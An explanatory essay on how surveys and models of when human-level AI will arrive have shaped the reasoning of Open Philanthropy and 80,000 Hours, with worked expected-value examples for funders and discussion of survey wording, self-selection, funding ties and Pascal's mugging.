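A charitable funder has to divide its budget every year between AI and causes such as malaria and pandemics, so it can't postpone a decision until a warning sign appears, as a government can. A student considering training for AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, can't wait for better forecasts either. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, and the career charity 80,000 Hours have both published their reasoning about arrival dates, so readers can see how much the surveys influenced it. Open Philanthropy's reasoning matters a great deal to the field because, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review of the funder's main forecasting model, it had $20 billion and probably most of the money in AI safety.

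### What an arrival date changes

If human-level AI is sixty years away, a funder can invest its money and leave most of the work to later researchers, who will know what the machines are like. If it is eight years away, nearly everyone who could help is already an adult, and training new researchers would take up much of the remaining time.

The date also affects which problems can wait. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can do research to compress decades of technological progress into years or months. They argue that some of the resulting problems will come before anyone can hand them to such an AI, and that some chances to act will pass early. These problems include new weapons, a seizure of power by whoever controls the AI, and what rights digital beings should have. They therefore disagree with some people who expect superintelligent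 AI and think the only task before it arrives is to make it do what people want, because it could then solve everything else.

Projects also differ in how soon they produce results. A programme whose first graduates start work in 2035 does little good if human-level AI arrives in 2031, and an emergency plan for 2030 is wasted if human-level AI arrives in 2080. A funder therefore needs to know how likely it is to arrive within particular periods, which she can't learn from a single headline date.

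### Karnofsky's 10%

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy was preparing to make AI risk a major priority. Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more (*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). He meant AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could qualify by doing most of the world's full-time jobs at about the cost of human workers. HLMI has to do every task, so transformative AI should normally arrive first.

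He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would also arrive at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1% or more. He wrote that without this view, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a lower priority.

Karnofsky discussed surveys first because he thought readers would expect them to be the best evidence, but he found that they gave "relatively little to go on". He used the part of Müller and Bostrom's survey that covered leading AI researchers. These researchers' median year for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2024 and their mean was 2034, both within the 20 years he was considering. But he suspected that most of them had answered without much thought. He also thought their dates might be too early, because people who answer such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late, because they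 may have overlooked how fast the field was growing.

He relied more on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. The advisers and three other early-career researchers listed kinds of reasoning that humans can do and AI could not yet reproduce. It was not clear that the list was long, or that anything on it would require decades of trial and error. The group's combined opinions pointed to a chance of at least 10% within 20 years.

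Karnofsky acknowledged that the three advisers were close friends of his and did not represent the field. He relied on a few people who had thought hard about the question rather than many who had not, which is reasonable if careful thought improves such forecasts. However, the discussions were mostly undocumented, so outsiders could not check them, and six people who talk to each other can easily share a mistake.

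He wrote that he would have seen the question quite differently if the surveys had put the 10% date much later. AI Impacts ran its first survey that same year. Its question about full automation of labor (FAOL) produced the later dates, but even there the pooled answers reached 10% after 20 years, in 2036, which was compatible with his minimum. Open Philanthropy itself later called the view "very contentious".

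### The survey beside the funder's own models

In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its senior researchers, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. Her "biological anchors" model estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI model as large as a human brain, and when someone could afford it. Another Open Philanthropy report estimated the chance of human-level AI from basic information: how long people had been trying to build it, how much they had invested, and that they had not yet succeeded.

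In September 2021, Karnofsky compared these forecasts with the survey of researchers and gave his own estimate.

| Forecast in the 2021 essay | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, asked about every task | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Biological anchors | More than 10% | About 50% by 2055 | About 80% |
| Estimate from basic information | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky | More than 10% | About 50% | About two-thirds |

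The researchers' figures appear to come from the 2016 AI Impacts survey. Karnofsky mentioned the FAOL answers in one sentence, saying that "slightly differently phrased questions" put to a minority of respondents had produced "much later estimates". He did not say that these estimates were 77 years later at the 50% point.

The survey probably had little influence on his estimate, since the biological anchors model alone would have given nearly the same figures. He used the survey mainly to show that he was not contradicting the experts. He also saw signs that researchers were not thinking very hard about the question, and he compared relying only on them to relying on solar or oil companies to forecast climate change.

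However, the model was not clearly more reliable. *Red Teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines*, a critical check of the essay, gives the model's estimate for 2036 as 18%, with a range from 2% to 45%. That range includes both the survey's 20% and the 8% from basic information. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with foreseeing how much AI would gain from greater computing power, but concludes that her date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". If that is right, the survey's date of about 2060 is no more plausible.

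Some readers wanted to wait until a mature field of experts agreed. Karnofsky replied that no such field existed and that the world might not have time to wait for one. Outside specialists had reviewed several of the reports. Some disagreed strongly, but he found no report that contradicted a clear consensus.

### Five groups of experts

80,000 Hours gives the researchers even less special treatment. Its review includes them as one of five groups and compares the years by which each group thought AGI had a 25% chance of arriving. Another group is Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record who have studied AI closely.

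| Group and date of forecast | 25% chance by | Reason to trust it | Reason to discount it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders, January 2025 | 2026 | They see new systems first | They benefit from hype |
| AI researchers, 2023 | About 2032 | They know the technology and are less self-selected | Their answers conflict, and some have proved wrong |
| Metaculus, January 2025 | 2027 | Good record on near-term events | Its users seem unusually interested in AI |
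| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2047 | Good record on near-term events | They know less about AI and answered before ChatGPT |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | About 2029 | Excellent record and more knowledge of AI | Its members are even more likely to think AI is important |

80,000 Hours gives some weight to every group and concludes that experts consider AGI before 2030 a realistic possibility, though many expect it much later. The choice of survey question hardly affects this conclusion. The median of the five groups' 25% dates is 2029. The FAOL curve reaches only 20% in 2051, so using it for the researchers would move their 25% date from about 2032 to after 2051. That would not change the median.

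The review also reports some news that makes AGI seem less urgent. In the year to February 2026, the Metaculus forecast moved two years later, to a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. The review's summary table still gives the earlier date of 2027.

80,000 Hours argues that disagreement among experts is no reason to do nothing, using the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts say is going to explode and 70% say won't. A sensible passenger would treat the danger as real. But the passenger can usually take another flight easily, whereas a funder who moves money to AI has to give up something else, such as malaria nets, so it matters to the funder whether the probability is 30% or 3%.

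### A project that needs AI by 2035

Suppose a safety project costs $1.5 million. It will do $10 million worth of good if human-level AI arrives by 2035, and none if it arrives later. Its expected benefit is

(probability of arrival by 2035) × $10 million.

The 2023 HLMI curve from AI Impacts gives 20% for 2031 and 50% for 2047. A straight line between those points gives 27.5% for 2035, so the probability is at least 25%. The FAOL curve from the same survey does not reach 10% until 2037, so its probability for 2035 is below 10%. The funder should therefore pay for the project if it uses the HLMI answers, which make the project worth at least $2.5 million, but not if it uses the FAOL answers, which make it worth less than $1 million.

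The direct answers show a similar difference. On average, respondents who gave probabilities put the chance within ten years at 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL.

A funder who can't decide between the questions could weight them. If the FAOL probability rises steadily to 10% in 2037, it is about 8.6% in 2035. The project breaks even at 15%, so with a weight of w on the HLMI answers she should fund it if

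0.275w + 0.086(1 − w) > 0.15,

which means that w must be greater than about 0.34. If she trusts the two questions equally, she should go ahead.

In December 2026 she would also have to account for the three years that have passed without HLMI. Removing those years from the curves lowers the two probabilities to about 21% and 6%. But progress since 2023 has often been faster than researchers expected, which is a reason to raise them again.

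She could not have learned any of this from the median year alone. One forecaster might give human-level AI a 5% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2045, while another gives it 20% by 2035 and 50% by 2070. The project would be worth four times as much on the second forecast, even though that forecast's median is 25 years later. The forecasts in Karnofsky's essay differed in the same way, though by much less. The researchers' median was five years later than the biological anchors model's, but they gave a slightly higher chance by 2036 (20% compared with 18%).

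The choice of question matters much less for slow projects. Suppose a training programme is useful only if human-level AI arrives after 2035. The chance of that is about 72% according to the HLMI answers and about 91% according to the FAOL answers. The programme's expected value therefore differs by a factor of less than 1.3 between the two sets of answers, so a funder could often approve it without deciding which to trust.

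### When a community expects AI sooner than its field

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related work, asked attendees when they expected AGI. Fifty-nine people agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and 73% gave 2035 or earlier. The median year for a 25% chance was 2030 among the 48 who answered that question.

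The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They took much of the wording, including "Think feasibility, not adoption", from the FAOL question, to which AI researchers had given a pooled date of 2116. Automating 90% of roles is easier than automating all of them, and the leaders answered more than two years later. No one has measured how much of the 83-year difference between the two groups' dates these changes explain. The leaders also agreed with each other far more than the researchers did, with the middle half of their dates running from 2031 to 2036.

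Their dates were related to how they wanted to spend money. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into preventing a takeover by AI with harmful goals, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards fewer.

The leaders may follow the evidence more closely than most researchers do, but self-selection alone could produce a large difference. In the 2023 survey, about 15% of the researchers who named years gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2030 or earlier. If such people were ten times as likely as their colleagues to join a community concerned with AI risk, they would make up

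(0.15 × 10) / (0.15 × 10 + 0.85) = 64%

of it. Most of the community would then expect HLMI by 2030, even if its members knew nothing that other researchers didn't.

Members also influence one another. A critic of the poll objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and had circulated memos by prominent figures before asking for opinions. One organiser agreed that the group was selected this way, but thought the memos had less effect because many people had already made up their minds.

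The poll is good evidence of what the people who run these organisations expect, and therefore what they are likely to fund. Outsiders need further reasons to adopt the same dates, such as evidence that the respondents have forecast well before. Todd found that AI experts and superforecasters had recently expected too little progress, which gives early dates some support, but he did not score the forecasts of the poll's respondents.

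### Who paid for the surveys

Grace and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund work on AI risk, funded their project, which covered the 2022 and 2023 surveys. They also thank Cotra, MacAskill and Alexander Berger, the head of Open Philanthropy, for help with the research. So a funder that bases its grants partly on arrival dates helped pay for evidence about those dates, and people who use the evidence helped the team that collected it.

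AI Impacts says in its FAQ that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so it has little reason to please any funder. Much of the money goes to respondents, which can make the sample more representative but doesn't reduce any influence funders have on the choice of questions. And easy funding removes the pressure to please funders only if money would still be easy to find after a result they disliked.

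The published results are a better defence. Grace and colleagues put the FAOL date of 2116, which weakens the case for urgency, in their abstract, and they released the anonymised answers for others to analyse. Open Philanthropy had also reached its 10% estimate before AI Impacts published any of its surveys, so the estimate did not depend on them.

The charge of selective reliance applies more to how people use the results. Vasco Grilo complained in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* (January 2025) that people concerned about AI hear mainly about the earlier dates. Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours both included the HLMI answers in their tables but left out the FAOL answers. 80,000 Hours suggests respondents may not have thought carefully about FAOL, but the same could be true of HLMI.

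Probability theory can be used to test whether a funder is using a survey fairly. Suppose she gives transformative AI a 10% chance within 20 years and thinks that a new survey is equally likely to produce an early or a late date. If an early date would raise her estimate to 12%, a late one must lower it to 8%, because the two estimates have to average 10%. If she would dismiss a late date as careless guessing, an early date can't support her estimate either. Karnofsky said that a much later 10% date would have changed his thinking, which suggests that he accepted this in principle.

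Other critics accuse Open Philanthropy of the opposite bias. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argues that the organisation's dates were too late and that these mistaken beliefs controlled funding. Someone replying to him doubts that Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 now looks less accurate than his own views. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. Open Philanthropy clearly did not just adopt the earliest date available.

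### Whether a small probability is enough

A common reply to these doubts is that the case for working on AI safety never depended on the median date. Karnofsky's argument needed only a 10% chance within 20 years, and the 2023 survey puts the chance at 10% or more by 2037 under both wordings. The difference between the two wordings' dates therefore matters more for deciding how much to spend and on which projects than for deciding whether to work on AI safety.

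A large enough disaster can seem to justify any expense to prevent it, however unlikely the disaster is. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed robber who promises his victim an enormous reward for handing over a wallet. Karnofsky had criticised such arguments himself, but he thought a 10% chance was large enough for people to judge sensibly. For comparison, he put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less. He also said his investigation could have led him to a lower figure for AI, for example if his advisers had found many more unsolved problems.

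The philosopher David Thorstad questions how much good it does to reduce such risks. Bio(un)ethical's *David Thorstad*, a podcast interview, covers several of his objections to longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a major priority. One of his arguments, from *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), does not depend on the arrival date. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

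v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

A project that cuts only this century's risk by a fraction f adds exactly f × v. Halving the risk therefore adds only half the value of one century, because the dangers of later centuries remain. Advocates of work on AI risk usually reply that the danger is concentrated in the period when advanced AI arrives and will fall sharply afterwards, which would make the gain much larger. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a fall.

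Funders can also make the case for AI safety grants without counting future generations. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and would then have a 5% chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is 0.5% of about eight billion people, or 40 million. Malaria, at about 600,000 deaths a year, would kill 12 million over those 20 years. The 5% is only a rough guide, because the survey question it comes from also covered permanent disempowerment and did not assume an early arrival. Funders also know much better how many deaths a malaria net prevents than how much an AI safety grant lowers the risk, and they could not learn the latter from a more accurate arrival date.
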